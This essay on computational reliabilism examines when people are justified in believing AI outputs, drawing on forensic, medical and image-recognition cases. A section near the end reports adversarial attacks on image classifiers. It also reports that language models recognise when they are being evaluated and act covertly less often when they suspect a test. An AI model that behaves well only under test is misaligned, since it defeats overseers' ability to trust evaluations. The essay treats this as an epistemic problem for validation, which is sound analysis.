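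Wu and Zhang also ran a better check, in which they gave simpler classifiers only the positions of points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. Those positions shouldn't depend on the camera, and accuracy was still between 79% and 84%. Camera differences therefore probably don't explain the whole result, but other differences might. Wu and Zhang say that organisations such as law firms and estate agents took most of the non-criminals' photographs for their websites, and some readers thought those men were smiling slightly. Wu and Zhang also concede that they couldn't control for social class, and expect the program would have done worse if they had.

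The case shows that a high score on a badly chosen set of photographs isn't evidence of accuracy in the world, but it doesn't show that real accuracy would be insufficient. If a program were right about nearly every man it flagged, across many cities, a reliabilist would have to take its outputs seriously even if no theory explained them. Durán, van der Vloed and colleagues (2024), in *From understanding to justifying*, a paper on forensic evidence, also criticise the choice of photographs and conclude that the technical indicators don't support the classifier. If so, the classifier can't be an example of a system that passes the technical tests but fails for other reasons, though Durán uses it as one in his chapter.

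The lack of a theory still matters. Durán and colleagues suggest that scientific indicators reflect how likely people thought a system was to be capable of the task before they saw any results. When success seemed very unlikely, an impressive result is more likely to come from a flaw in the test than from a discovery, so people should look hard for flaws before believing the result.

### A drug for COVID-19

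Durán cites BenevolentAI as an example of a system that does well. It searches biomedical data for new uses of existing drugs. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a team led by Peter Richardson used it to identify baricitinib, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis, as a possible treatment.

For technical performance, Durán points to the system's search method. BenevolentAI stores information about diseases, genes and drugs as a network and looks for promising routes through it with best-first search, which has a long record of success on this kind of problem. For scientific practice, he points to the network's contents, which come from research papers and medical and industry data. These sources linked baricitinib to AAK1 and GAK, two proteins that help viruses enter cells, and to JAK1 and JAK2, which take part in inflammation. Drugs such as sunitinib and erlotinib acted only on AAK1. Durán compares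 the system with an imaginary one, BenevolentAI\*, that recommends the same drug from patterns in data alone. He argues that researchers would have less reason to believe BenevolentAI\* until they had connected its answer with what they know about the disease and run some clinical trials.

The social indicators became relevant after the team announced its result. Favalli and colleagues objected that blocking JAK1 and JAK2 would also weaken the body's response to viruses, which could expose some patients, especially those with weak immune systems, to infections such as shingles. Richardson's team largely accepted the point for those patients and continued its research. According to Durán, further laboratory tests confirmed the team's belief in the drug. He concludes that sound engineering and science weren't enough, because debate was needed to establish which patients the recommendation applied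 to.

The debate was clearly useful, but it was mostly about baricitinib. Favalli's objection would have been just as good if a pharmacologist had proposed the drug. One drug that works is little evidence of how often the system's proposals are right. To learn that, researchers would need to follow up a long list of its proposals, including the ones that failed. And once laboratory tests and trials support the drug, people have reason to believe it works whether or not BenevolentAI is reliable. Durán's social type combines evidence about a system with evidence about one of its outputs, but only evidence about the system helps people judge its next output.

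### Asthma and pneumonia

Durán uses a medical case to argue that technical and scientific indicators can be insufficient even together. Rich Caruana and colleagues describe a neural network that predicted how dangerous pneumonia would be for each patient and rated patients with asthma as low risk. Durán accepts that this was statistically accurate. But, following Theunissen and Browning, he says physicians assume that such a prediction compares patients who all get the same care, whereas the network had learned from patients whose care differed. If hospitals treat asthma patients with pneumonia more intensively, those patients may do well because of the treatment, and one whom a physician sent home because of a low score could die.

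Durán infers that the system had the technical and scientific indicators and was still open to question, so social assessment had to supply what was missing. It isn't clear that the system had the scientific ones, because he lists expert knowledge among them, and the developers needed an expert who could tell them how hospitals treat asthma. Whether the output supports a belief also depends on exactly what the belief is. "Asthma patients who get the usual care are at low risk" may be true and well supported by the output, but the network, however reliable, didn't predict that a given asthma patient would be safe at home.

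### Computer evidence in court

In the 2024 paper, Durán and colleagues apply the three types to programs that compare faces and voices in criminal cases. Three of the four authors work at the Netherlands Forensic Institute. The question is typically whether the person on a security camera is the suspect, or whether two recordings contain the same voice. The program gives the pair a similarity score, and the expert turns the score into a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if it comes from one person than if it comes from two. If scores close to 0.8 are 50 times as common among pairs of images of the same person as among pairs of different people, a score of 0.8 gives a likelihood ratio of 50. The odds of guilt also depend on the rest of the evidence, so they aren't necessarily 50 to 1. The court needs to know whether the likelihood ratio of 50 is correct.

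Most of the technical indicators of reliability concern testing. Experts should validate a face or voice recognition program in general, then for forensic use, then under the conditions of the case. If developers have tested a voice program only on native speakers of American English, nobody knows how well it does with other accents. The same applies to poor lighting, background noise and the angle of a face. Code that colleagues have reviewed also deserves more confidence than a script one person wrote in a hurry. The scientific indicator is that faces and voices identify people, as everyone knows from daily life. That makes the task possible, but it doesn't show that a given program can do it with grainy footage.

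Social indicators include peer review, professional standards and the certification of experts. American judges already use some of these, since the Daubert ruling on scientific evidence counts peer-reviewed publication and general acceptance among the signs of a valid method. Durán and colleagues expect expert witnesses to rely mainly on technical indicators, and judges and juries to rely mainly on social ones, which are easier for outsiders to check. They conclude that people are justified in believing these programs' output for both faces and voices. Their paper presents no new measurements, so this conclusion depends on earlier tests of the programs and on how well experts validate them in each case.

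Durán and colleagues also think that social indicators would have warned outsiders about Wu and Zhang, who hadn't published in a peer-reviewed journal. But these indicators can mislead, as a very similar study shows. Hashemi and Hall reported 97% accuracy at telling criminals from non-criminals, in a peer-reviewed journal from a well-regarded publisher. Bowyer and colleagues point out that the study's images of criminals all came from one collection of mugshots, while its images of non-criminals all came from five other collections. Hashemi or Hall later told Bowyer's team that they had agreed to retract the paper.

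### Weighing the indicators

Durán leaves open how much weight each indicator should have and what people should do when indicators conflict. Durán and colleagues say that there is no objective way to rank the indicators by importance, and that the degree of justification might shift with people's preferences. They also warn of a "tyranny of the few", in which people judge a system by a handful of indicators because the rest are unavailable. If a company keeps the details of its voice program secret, for example, they suggest giving more weight to the judgement of the experts who use it.

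The two texts disagree on whether a system needs every type of indicator. The chapter calls technical and scientific indicators necessary, while the forensic paper allows strong grounds of one kind to make up for the lack of another. The chapter isn't consistent on this, since Durán allows that people can be justified in believing the imaginary BenevolentAI\*, which has no scientific knowledge built in, once researchers have assessed its output. The forensic paper's view is more plausible, since people had good reason to use aspirin long before anyone knew how it worked.

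The weights given to indicators of reliability also don't seem to be a matter of preference, because how often a program is right doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. An indicator should count for as much as people can learn from it about how often the program is right. The likelihood ratio, which Durán and colleagues use for faces and voices, would work for indicators too. If 80% of reliable medical programs and 60% of unreliable ones pass peer review, passing has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3. If 90% of reliable programs and 5% of unreliable ones pass an independent trial on a hospital's own patients, passing the trial has a ratio of 18.

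The same method works when evidence conflicts, and one good trial can reasonably outweigh five weak indicators. With these invented figures, passing peer review but failing the trial would cut a program's odds of being reliable to about a seventh of what they were, if the two pieces of evidence were independent. Hundreds of hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, for example, but it did poorly in an independent test. Hospitals can easily buy a bad program, so the test should count for much more than the model's wide use.

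Nobody has the real figures, although researchers could estimate some of them by looking back at programs whose performance later became clear. Indicators that depend on each other are a harder problem. If reviewers approve a paper because it reports 97% accuracy, their approval adds little evidence beyond that figure. If a hospital buys a program because other hospitals have bought it, its purchase adds almost none. Someone who counts each of these as a separate indicator counts the same evidence several times.

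Schmidt and Blatt argue that an assessment of reliability must also consider the ethical stakes. Although the stakes don't change how often a program is right, they affect how much evidence people should demand before they act. A court should demand more than someone choosing a film.

Durán's list of indicators gives no grounds for rejecting a proposed indicator as worthless, because he doesn't claim that the list is complete and declines to say what makes an indicator confer reliability. The forensic paper even counts a full explanation of how an algorithm works as a social indicator, although Durán presents computational reliabilism as the alternative to such explanations.

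Agreement with accepted science seems to be the strictest item on the list, but it depends on the science of the time. In the nineteenth century, Cesare Lombroso taught that criminals are born and that their faces show it, and he founded a school of criminology on the idea. A program like Wu and Zhang's would have had a prominent theory and a community of experts behind it at the time. Bowyer and colleagues say that critics eventually discredited Lombroso's research because it lacked valid control groups, and they found much the same fault in the modern studies. A stricter rule would count something as an indicator only if reliable systems have it more often than unreliable ones. That would exclude advertising and popularity among people who haven't tested the system. It would also have excluded the approval of Lombroso's school, whose members would presumably have approved of the program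 whether or not it worked.

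## Can reliability be established without knowing how a system works?

A hospital could collect every indicator on Durán's list and still not know why its sepsis program flags one patient and not another. Many philosophers and computer scientists think people should justify an output by showing how the program reached it, an approach Durán calls transparency. On his definition, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if she has been shown, directly or indirectly, the path through the algorithm that led to the output, and she has reasons to believe that the algorithm took that path.

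One of his examples is LIME, a method for explaining individual decisions of any program that sorts things into classes. Suppose a program predicts that a patient has flu. LIME builds a much simpler model that behaves like the program for similar patients, and uses it to identify the symptoms that mattered. Sneezing and a headache might have counted towards flu, and the lack of fatigue against it. A physician can compare this explanation with what she knows about flu, but she also needs a reason to believe that it accurately describes how the program worked.

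### Explaining the explanation

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that transparency can't supply a reason to trust an algorithm. Suppose program A classifies pictures of moles, and program P explains A's answers by relating them to the size, shape and colour of each mole. P draws a heat map or a decision tree that the physician finds convincing. But P may have ignored variables that A used, and for all she knows P is as opaque as A, so the opacity has only moved from A to P. If a third program has to explain P, the same question arises about that one.

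This regress starts only if P has to be transparent, but a reliabilist needs P only to be reliable, which people can test. For example, researchers could train a program on pictures in which every melanoma has a blue square in the corner, so that they know what the program has learned to look for, and then check whether P highlights the square. Explanation methods have done badly in some tests of this general kind. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) cites one study in which such methods produced reassuring explanations for untrained programs. Poor test results are a much better reason to distrust an explanation than the fact that an algorithm wrote it.

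Durán and Jongsma make the same objection to audits, which the researcher Jenna Burrell had recommended. They argue that nobody can survey the code of these systems, and that a higher-level audit just moves the problem to that level. But Burrell wanted auditors to examine both an algorithm's code and how it functions. If examining how it functions means giving it cases and checking its answers, that is validation, which Durán and Jongsma support.

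Durán also argues that transparency is circular. He says that when Wu and Zhang cited a high AUC to defend their classifier of "criminal" faces, they were justifying its outputs with the same functions that had computed them. The example doesn't support his argument, because AUC compares a program's outputs with labels the program didn't produce. It is outside evidence of the kind Durán himself counts as technical performance. Examining the steps that led to a result isn't circular either. A reader of a proof checks the steps that produced the conclusion, but she checks them against rules she already accepts.

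Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology* raises two objections to transparency, which it calls "transparency regress" and "bootstrapping". In epistemology, bootstrapping usually means using a source to establish its own reliability. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel made the idea famous with the example of a driver who never checks her fuel gauge against the tank. Each time the gauge reads "full", she believes that the tank is full and notes that the gauge was right. After many such readings, she concludes that the gauge is accurate. Vogel used this example to argue against reliabilism. If the gauge's reliability is enough to justify her belief about the tank, it's hard to say where her reasoning goes wrong. Durán and Formanek's JJ principle would block her conclusion, since it requires independent support for the claim that the gauge is reliable. Without that principle, computational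 reliabilism is at least as vulnerable to bootstrapping as transparency is.

### Believing an output and acting on it

Durán and Jongsma don't think a reliable algorithm settles what a physician should do. They imagine one that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. To keep the baby safe, some physicians would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both groups can accept the output, so being justified in believing it isn't enough to justify either action.

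The two groups can accept the same estimate of a baby's risk and still disagree about whether to treat. Suppose the program puts the risk of infection at 20%. A physician who thinks an untreated infection is nine times as bad as needless antibiotics should treat whenever the risk is above 10%, so this baby would get antibiotics. One who thinks it is only three times as bad should wait until the risk is above 25%. Testing the program cannot settle their disagreement, because the tests don't measure how bad each mistake would be.

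Durán and Jongsma add that a justified belief in the result is *necessary* for acting on it. That holds only if the result is the 20% figure, because the physician who treats the baby thinks it probably doesn't have sepsis. And even if she seriously doubted the figure, she might still reasonably treat the baby, as long as she thought the true risk was probably above 10%.

### Validation or explanation?

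In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, Alex John London (2019) defends opaque systems by pointing out that much of medicine is already opaque. Physicians have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for decades, although researchers are still unsure why it works. London argues that medical theories are often incomplete or mistaken, so careful testing of how well a system does a particular task should count for more than an explanation of how it works.

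The drugs encainide and flecainide show that a treatment can harm patients even when there is a good explanation of why it should help them. Extra heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death, and these drugs suppress them, so physicians had a clear reason to expect the drugs to save lives. But in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in the 1980s, patients who took them died at more than twice the rate of patients who took a placebo.

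This argument is strong when people have to choose between a tested system and an explained one, but an explanation may still add something to a system that has already been tested. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring argue that it can add a good deal. They defend *post hoc* explanations, which a second program such as LIME works out from the first program's inputs and outputs. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that these explanations must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the original program completely would make the original unnecessary. Hatherley and colleagues reply that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the program's reasoning. People rely on human experts' explanations even though these often don't match how the experts reached their judgements.

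Their best evidence is a study by Julian Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays with a program's help. Radiologists who also saw heat maps of the areas that influenced the program were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only its answers. They were also more likely to follow the program when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

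A program's overall reliability doesn't show which of its answers to doubt. If a radiologist knows only that a program is right about 90% of X-rays, she has the same reason to believe each of its answers. A heat map might show that for one patient the program relied on a metal clip and not the lung, which would be a reason to doubt that answer. Durán similarly allows in a footnote that a defender of post hoc explanations could use them to argue that Wu and Zhang's program took no account of anything scientifically important in the pictures.

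In some other studies that Hatherley and colleagues cite, people did worse with explanations than without them. In one, people reported about as much trust when given explanations with no content as when given real ones. Trials are therefore needed to find out whether heat maps help radiologists, just as they are needed to find out whether the program works. This means the defence of post hoc explanations relies on the sort of outside evidence that London recommends.

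### Alvarado's three challenges

Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, raises three problems for outside evidence. They concern how warrant passes from the indicators to the system, whether anyone can judge an artefact's reliability without considering its internal features, and how opacity affects people's knowledge of errors.

Warrant is whatever entitles a person to a belief. The physician may have excellent warrant for believing that a skilled team built her sepsis program and that reviewers approved it, but she needs warrant for believing that the program is usually right. Durán replies that there is nothing "spooky" about how indicators confer reliability, since people already credit microscopes in this way. However, opticians can explain why a lens of a certain shape magnifies, and no comparable law connects good programming practice to a neural network's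 being right about sepsis.

A system can also warrant less trust than any of its parts. Suppose a program has 20 components, each of which works correctly 99% of the time, and a single failure spoils the output. If the failures are independent, the program works only about 82% of the time.

A test of the whole program avoids this problem. If a hospital checks the program on 300 patients chosen at random and finds no errors, it can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%, because a program with a higher rate would pass this test less than 5% of the time. Ordinary statistics justifies this inference from the test to the program, provided that future patients resemble those 300. So Alvarado's challenge is serious for indicators such as expertise and peer review taken alone, but much less serious for validation.

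His challenge about internal features starts from the fact that an artefact's reliability depends on what is inside it. This doesn't mean that a person has to know what is inside it to know that it is reliable. For example, a cook can find out whether an oven holds its temperature by putting a thermometer in it.

Knowing how a system works is more valuable when people use it in new conditions. The guidance software that Ariane 5 inherited from Ariane 4 stored one number in a format that could hold nothing above 32,767. An engineer who knew this, and knew how fast the new rocket would travel sideways, could have predicted the failure without a launch. An outside test of the guidance unit on a simulated Ariane 5 flight path could also have revealed the problem, but the official inquiry found that nobody had run one. The engineers would have needed to think of that test, and knowing about the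 number format would have given them a reason to run it.

Durán's indicators already include a good deal of knowledge about how a system works. He lists the choice of a network's architecture among the indicators of technical performance, and he says that experts add to reliability by specifying an algorithm's internal structures and operations. This evidence is external to the algorithm only in the sense that it concerns what people did, including how they designed the algorithm's internals.

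Durán and Jongsma go further and call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that a black box is reliable. They can't mean this strictly, because they also argue that transparency never overcomes opacity. If people needed a kind of transparency they could never have, nobody could establish that any black box is reliable, which is the sceptical conclusion Durán and Jongsma set out to avoid. They probably mean that transparency is one useful indicator among others. Durán argues separately that people should abandon transparency as an epistemology of algorithms. This fits his theory better but leaves no obvious place for the heat maps that helped the radiologists.

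Errors are the hardest of the three problems for Durán. In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) had already argued that some opacity doesn't come from the limitations of the person looking at the system. If so, better training for physicians wouldn't remove it. Suppose a hospital finds that a system made mistakes on 20 of 1,000 patients. The hospital knows the error rate is about 2%, but not whether the mistakes are scattered at random or all involve people on dialysis, which would be far worse for the next dialysis patient. Staff can look for a pattern by sorting the mistakes by age, sex or diagnosis, but a record with just 30 yes-or-no entries allows over a billion combinations, which is too many to check.

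Durán accepts that reliable algorithms sometimes fail, but his account tells people how to count errors and not how to find their source.

The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine shows how testing a system from outside and examining its software can complement each other. According to Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, a hospital physicist and the machine's operator found by experiment that they could reproduce one kind of overdose by typing in the treatment settings very quickly. Explaining why fast typing mattered, and repairing the fault, took people who could examine the software. With a neural network, there may be nobody who can explain and repair such a fault.

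### Attackers, and systems that recognise a test

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to an input that makes a system give a wrong answer. In a well-known example from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015) started with a photograph that a neural network labelled a panda with 57.7% confidence. After they altered the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, the network labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

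This discovery did not change the network's accuracy on ordinary photographs. A random test on 300 pictures would almost certainly have missed the problem, because pictures like the altered panda hardly ever occur unless somebody makes them. If someone has a motive to fool a system, for instance by altering scans to get an insurer to pay for a treatment, its score on randomly chosen cases is weak evidence of how often it will be right. Testers can hire attackers of their own, but if those attackers fail, a better one might still succeed.

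Goodfellow and colleagues used the network's internal numbers to calculate whether to raise or lower each pixel's value, and so exposed a weakness that ordinary testing had missed. Finding such a weakness doesn't always require inside knowledge. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot and colleagues (2017) attacked a commercial image classifier using only the answers it gave to pictures they sent. They trained a substitute network to imitate it, then altered pictures to fool the substitute. The real classifier got 84% of the altered pictures wrong.

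Validation relies on a system behaving in tests as it does in use, so it can also fail when the system can detect a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and switched the pollution controls fully on only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the official tests would not have exposed the problem, because the cars would have passed again.

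The physician's sepsis program could not tell a test from real use unless someone built in that ability. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, can pick it up without anyone intending it. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell test transcripts from records of real use. The best model had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

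Recognising a test matters most if it changes what the model does. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They had trained two OpenAI models to avoid covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from users. In tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But after training, the models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and they were less likely to act covertly when they did. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from recognising the test, and it's unclear how much would carry over to ordinary use.

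A test can become much less informative if unreliable systems can recognise it. In the last section's invented example, 90% of reliable systems and 5% of unreliable ones passed a trial, so a pass had a likelihood ratio of 18. Suppose half of the unreliable systems can recognise the trial and behave well until it is over. Then about 52% of unreliable systems pass, and the ratio falls to 1.7. A larger trial would hardly help, because the systems that recognise the trial would pass that too.

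People have two ways to check a system that may behave differently when it detects a test. They can measure it where it has no sign of a test, as West Virginia University researchers did when they put measuring equipment in Volkswagens and drove them on ordinary roads. They can also examine the system's internal activity. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model recognised many of the test scenarios as artificial. The company's researchers found patterns of internal activity connected with that recognition and suppressed them, and in some tests the model then behaved somewhat worse. This gave them evidence about how far the good results depended on the model's recognising the test, which they couldn't have got by repeating the original tests. This method also needs validation, since the researchers might have suppressed something other than what they intended.

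### How much inside knowledge do people need?

These problems don't mean that someone must examine every step of a computation. The useful facts about the inside of a system can be few and specific, such as the size of a number format or whether a car's software reads the steering angle, and someone other than the user can know them. The critics haven't shown that a physician needs any inside knowledge of a sepsis program if the hospital has tested it on a fair sample of its own patients and nobody is trying to fool it.

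The case for examining how a system works is stronger when people want to rely on it in untested conditions, or when it may behave differently under test. Even then, outside evidence can sometimes be enough, if someone thinks of the right test or watches the system in real use. But watching it in use reveals a failure only after it has happened. That may be acceptable for a program that sorts photographs, but much less so for a medical system, where the first sign of a fault could be a patient's death.

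## Reliable for which cases, for which user, and how reliable?

Suppose the hospital has tested its sepsis program on a fair sample of its own patients, and the program was right about 95% of them. The physician still doesn't know how likely it is to be right about the patient in front of her. Perhaps 90% of the hospital's patients are common cases, and the program is right about 98% of those. The other 10% are rare cases, such as people on dialysis, and it is right about only 68% of those. The overall accuracy is still 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 68% = 95%, but if her patient is on dialysis, the program has nearly a one in three chance of being wrong.

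When a user believes a program's output about a patient on dialysis, she is believing a computer, believing this particular program, and believing this program about a dialysis patient. All three descriptions are true, but each describes a way of forming beliefs with a different success rate. A reliabilist has to decide which rate to use in judging whether the user's belief is justified. Epistemologists call this the generality problem.

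### One belief, many processes

Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, illustrate the problem with an example. Smith looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple nearby and believes that it is a maple. The events in her eyes and brain that caused this belief happened only once, so they have no success rate. Only a *type* of process has one, because it can recur. But the same events belong to several types: Smith formed a belief by sight, and she may have identified the tree by the shape of a leaf. Because she was looking through a window pane, she also identified the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, a type of process that usually fails.

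Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution to the generality problem. First, reliabilists need a general rule for picking the type of process, so that they can't choose case by case whatever gives the answer they want. Otherwise they are like someone who says that the suitable type of horse wins races, but decides which type was suitable by looking at the winners. Second, the success rates of the types picked must match how well justified the beliefs seem to be. Third, the rule mustn't borrow from a rival theory, as it would if the only two types were belief on adequate evidence and belief on inadequate evidence. Conee and Feldman look for such a rule in common sense, in science and in the context of each case. They find none, and conclude that process reliabilism fails.

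A description can be too narrow to be useful. The narrowest description of the physician's belief covers one patient at one moment, and the success rate over a single case is either 0% or 100%. The philosopher James Beebe proposed a rule that keeps dividing a type by every factor that makes a statistical difference to its success. In *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?* (2013), Dutant and Olsson proved that his rule either gives no definite answer or makes reliability the same thing as truth. If reliability is the same thing as truth, every true belief counts as justified, including lucky guesses. An example from Jack Lyons shows how this happens. Someone who multiplies positive whole numbers by adding them gets only 2 × 2 right, yet "adding in order to multiply 2 by 2" describes a process that never fails.

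The physician would still face this difficulty if she gave up reliabilism. Anyone who reasons that a program is usually right, and so is probably right this time, is already treating the current case as a member of some group of cases. A colleague who assigns it to a different group can cite the 68% instead of the 95%.

### Choosing the range

Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, keeps the process type broad, as "believing what this AI system outputs", but narrows the set of cases over which to measure reliability, because AI systems do badly when researchers count every input they could receive. He cites a study by Michael Alcorn and colleagues in which an image-recognition system identified vehicles perfectly in ordinary positions but got 97% of their possible poses wrong, for example mistaking an overturned school bus for a snowplough. Such errors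 seem a poor reason to disbelieve the system about an upright bus.

Buijsman's first restriction is that only cases with inputs similar to those of the actual case should count. One way computer scientists measure similarity is to take the difference between two cases on each variable, divide it by how much that variable typically varies, and add up the results. If patients' ages typically differ from the median by 15 years and their temperatures by half a degree, two patients who differ by 15 years and half a degree are two units apart.

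Buijsman illustrates this with programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They were right about 99% of the time for white men, but 65.3% of the time for the group on which they did worst. If the photograph shows a white man, the similar cases are mostly other white men, so a user can be justified in believing the answer, but may not be if the photograph shows a black woman. He adds that the local success mustn't be an accident, and here it isn't, because the developers had trained the programs mainly on white men's faces.

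His second restriction is on content. An image-recognition system may be good at recognizing teapots and bad at recognizing printers, so its record on teapots doesn't support the belief that there is a printer in the picture. A medical test's positive and negative results can also differ in reliability. Suppose 1% of people have a condition, and a test for it has a *sensitivity* of 95%, meaning that it flags 95% of those who have the condition, and a *specificity* of 95%, meaning that it clears 95% of those who don't. Out of 10,000 people, 100 have the condition and the test flags 95 of them. It also flags 495 of the other 9,900. The test gives the right result for 95% of people overall, but only 95 of its 590 positive results are right, or about 16%, compared with more than 99.9% of its 9,410 negative results.

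Buijsman would also count the cases in which the answer *should* have been positive. Here that adds only the five people the test missed, and 95 out of 595 is still about 16%. But this part of his rule fails for a very cautious test, such as one that flags only 10 of the 100 people with the condition and nobody else. Its positive results are always right, yet by Buijsman's count it succeeds in 10 cases out of 100, which would mean we shouldn't believe them. The missed cases are a reason to doubt a *negative* result. Someone deciding whether to believe an answer should look at how often that answer is right.

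The distance measure is also a problem because it treats a patient on dialysis as close to someone who matches her in every other way, even though dialysis is the difference that affects how well the program works. One could give dialysis more weight, but people would learn to do that by noticing where the program fails, and Buijsman wants to set the range without looking at success rates. He also says only that the range should be reasonably large but not too large.

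The physician needn't be so strict. She can use what she knows about where the program fails, and go by the narrowest group with enough evidence. If the hospital tested 100 rare cases and the program was right about 68, its true success rate for such patients is probably within 9 percentage points of 68%. With only 10 rare cases, the margin would be nearly 30 points, and the average for a larger group might be a better guide. She can use this rule to decide what to expect given her evidence, but it doesn't identify a success rate that makes her belief justified whether or not she knows about it, which Durán's definition requires. On that point, Conee and Feldman's objection still stands.

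### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology sorted treatment options for cancer patients into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended", drawing on American guidelines and the expertise of physicians at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. Durán cites it as a system that was only *locally* reliable. He writes that it gave accurate diagnoses and treatments in the United States, but that in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the judgement of local clinicians.

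The published figures vary. Most measure *concordance*, which is how often a hospital's own specialists chose a treatment that Watson also offered. Business Insider's *Here's how often IBM's Watson agrees with doctors* gives 96.4% for lung cancer at a hospital in India. IBM reports concordance of 73% for high-risk colon cancer and 49% for certain gastric cancers at a hospital in Incheon, South Korea. The 2026 systematic review *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* covers 26 studies of Watson, with results from 23.2% to 95.83%.

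Averages also hid lower agreement for some groups of patients within a single hospital. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* reports on 250 patients in Shanghai. Watson agreed with the specialists on treatment for 91% of them, but for only 72% of those with stage II rectal cancer.

Concordance, however, measures agreement rather than accuracy. It can be too lenient, because researchers often count agreement if the specialists' choice is among Watson's "recommended" or "for consideration" options, as Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021) do when reporting overall concordance in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*. It can also be too harsh. IBM attributed the low Korean figure to differences in guidelines and drug availability, and *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* mentions a Chinese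 review in which cost was the main reason for disagreement. A Korean oncologist who rejects a drug because she can't get it hasn't shown that Watson was wrong about which drug works best. She might be justified in believing that New York specialists would recommend the drug, but not that it is the best choice for her patient.

For the same reason, high concordance in America would not show that Watson was reliable there. Fortune (2018) described documents, obtained by the medical news site Stat, that contained several examples of unsafe and incorrect recommendations. According to the documents, this was partly because Watson was trained on hypothetical cases instead of real patients' records. IBM called this account inaccurate and out of date, and no patients came to harm. In Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, physicians outside the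 United States complain that the advice favoured American patients and methods. Durán also notes that many of the claims for Watson were exaggerated. Watson clearly agreed with doctors more in some places than in others, but the concordance figures don't measure how patients did when their doctors followed its advice, so it is a doubtful example of local reliability.

### General-purpose language models

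Watson for Oncology had one task, whereas a large language model may answer questions about geography, law and drug doses, so its overall success rate depends on what people ask it. Suppose a model is right about 99% of questions on capital cities and 60% of questions on drug interactions. Someone who asks nine questions about capitals for every one about drugs will find it right about 95% of the time. A pharmacist who asks them in the opposite proportion will find it right about 64% of the time, and both could honestly report their figure as the model's accuracy.

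Buijsman rejects measuring reliability over the tasks the designers had in mind, because GPT-3, an early large language model, handled many more language tasks than its makers seem to have expected. Users could surely be justified in relying on it for a task at which it was unexpectedly good. His own restrictions work better, since the pharmacist must look at the model's record on drug interactions and ignore its record on capitals. But it is hard to judge how similar two pieces of text are. "Is this drug safe during pregnancy?" and "Is this drug safe after pregnancy?" differ by one word and may have different answers.

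If a language model's answer makes ten claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the answer has only about a 60% chance of containing no mistakes. So a statement that a language model is reliable is hard to interpret unless it specifies the task, the kinds of question people ask, and whether success means a correct claim or a correct answer.

### The same output, two users

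Even when the system and the case stay the same, reliability can depend on the user. According to Durán and Formanek's formula, a belief is justified if it results from a reliable computational process. Schmidt and Blatt object that no human belief results from a purely computational process. The user has to read the result, interpret it and decide whether to accept it, and these steps are part of the process that has to be reliable.

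Schmidt and Blatt's first example is a label on the screen of a rescue robot, "door, 100%". An inexperienced operator might conclude that the object is certainly a door. Someone who knows the system's limitations would be more cautious, because the figure is the program's confidence score and may not match how often such labels are right. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that the same output can be part of an unreliable process for the inexperienced operator and a reliable one for the person who knows the system's limitations.

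A second example compares two people who form the same belief, whereas in the first, one person could be said to believe that the object is certainly a door and the other that it probably is. The same robot now maps the radiation in a building. Its developers designed the map for radiation from solid objects, so it can mislead in a contaminated laboratory where the source isn't solid. Gamma rays can also overlap with alpha or beta rays, which then don't show up on the map. If the map is right in 90 rooms out of 100, and a trained police officer recognises and ignores 8 of its 10 errors, she believes it 92 times and is right 90 times, or about 98%. An untrained officer believes the map every time and is right 90% of the time. In an ordinary room both officers look at the same map and form the same belief, but the trained officer's belief comes from a more reliable process.

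Conee and Feldman similarly observed that when an expert naturalist and a novice look at the same maple and both call it a maple, the expert's belief is better justified because her way of identifying trees is better.

Schmidt and Blatt distinguish *computer reliability*, how often the system's results are correct, from *human-computer reliability*, how often the person ends up with a true belief. They are right that the second matters for justification, so testing a sepsis program without its users can't establish whether the physicians who use it will have justified beliefs. Users can lower the success rate as well as raise it. If the trained officer had ignored the map in 8 rooms where it was right, she would have been right only 82 times out of 92, or 89%. Later experiments on overreliance measure how well real users decide when to follow a system. Schmidt and Blatt think most users will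 need certification by others to judge a system at all.

Durán has since written that the process includes both the algorithm and the setting in which people use it. Schmidt and Blatt point out that he doesn't work out the consequences. One is that a reliable algorithm may belong to many processes, some of them unreliable, so his definition can't support a single verdict on everyone who believes an output.

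### Do the stakes raise the threshold?

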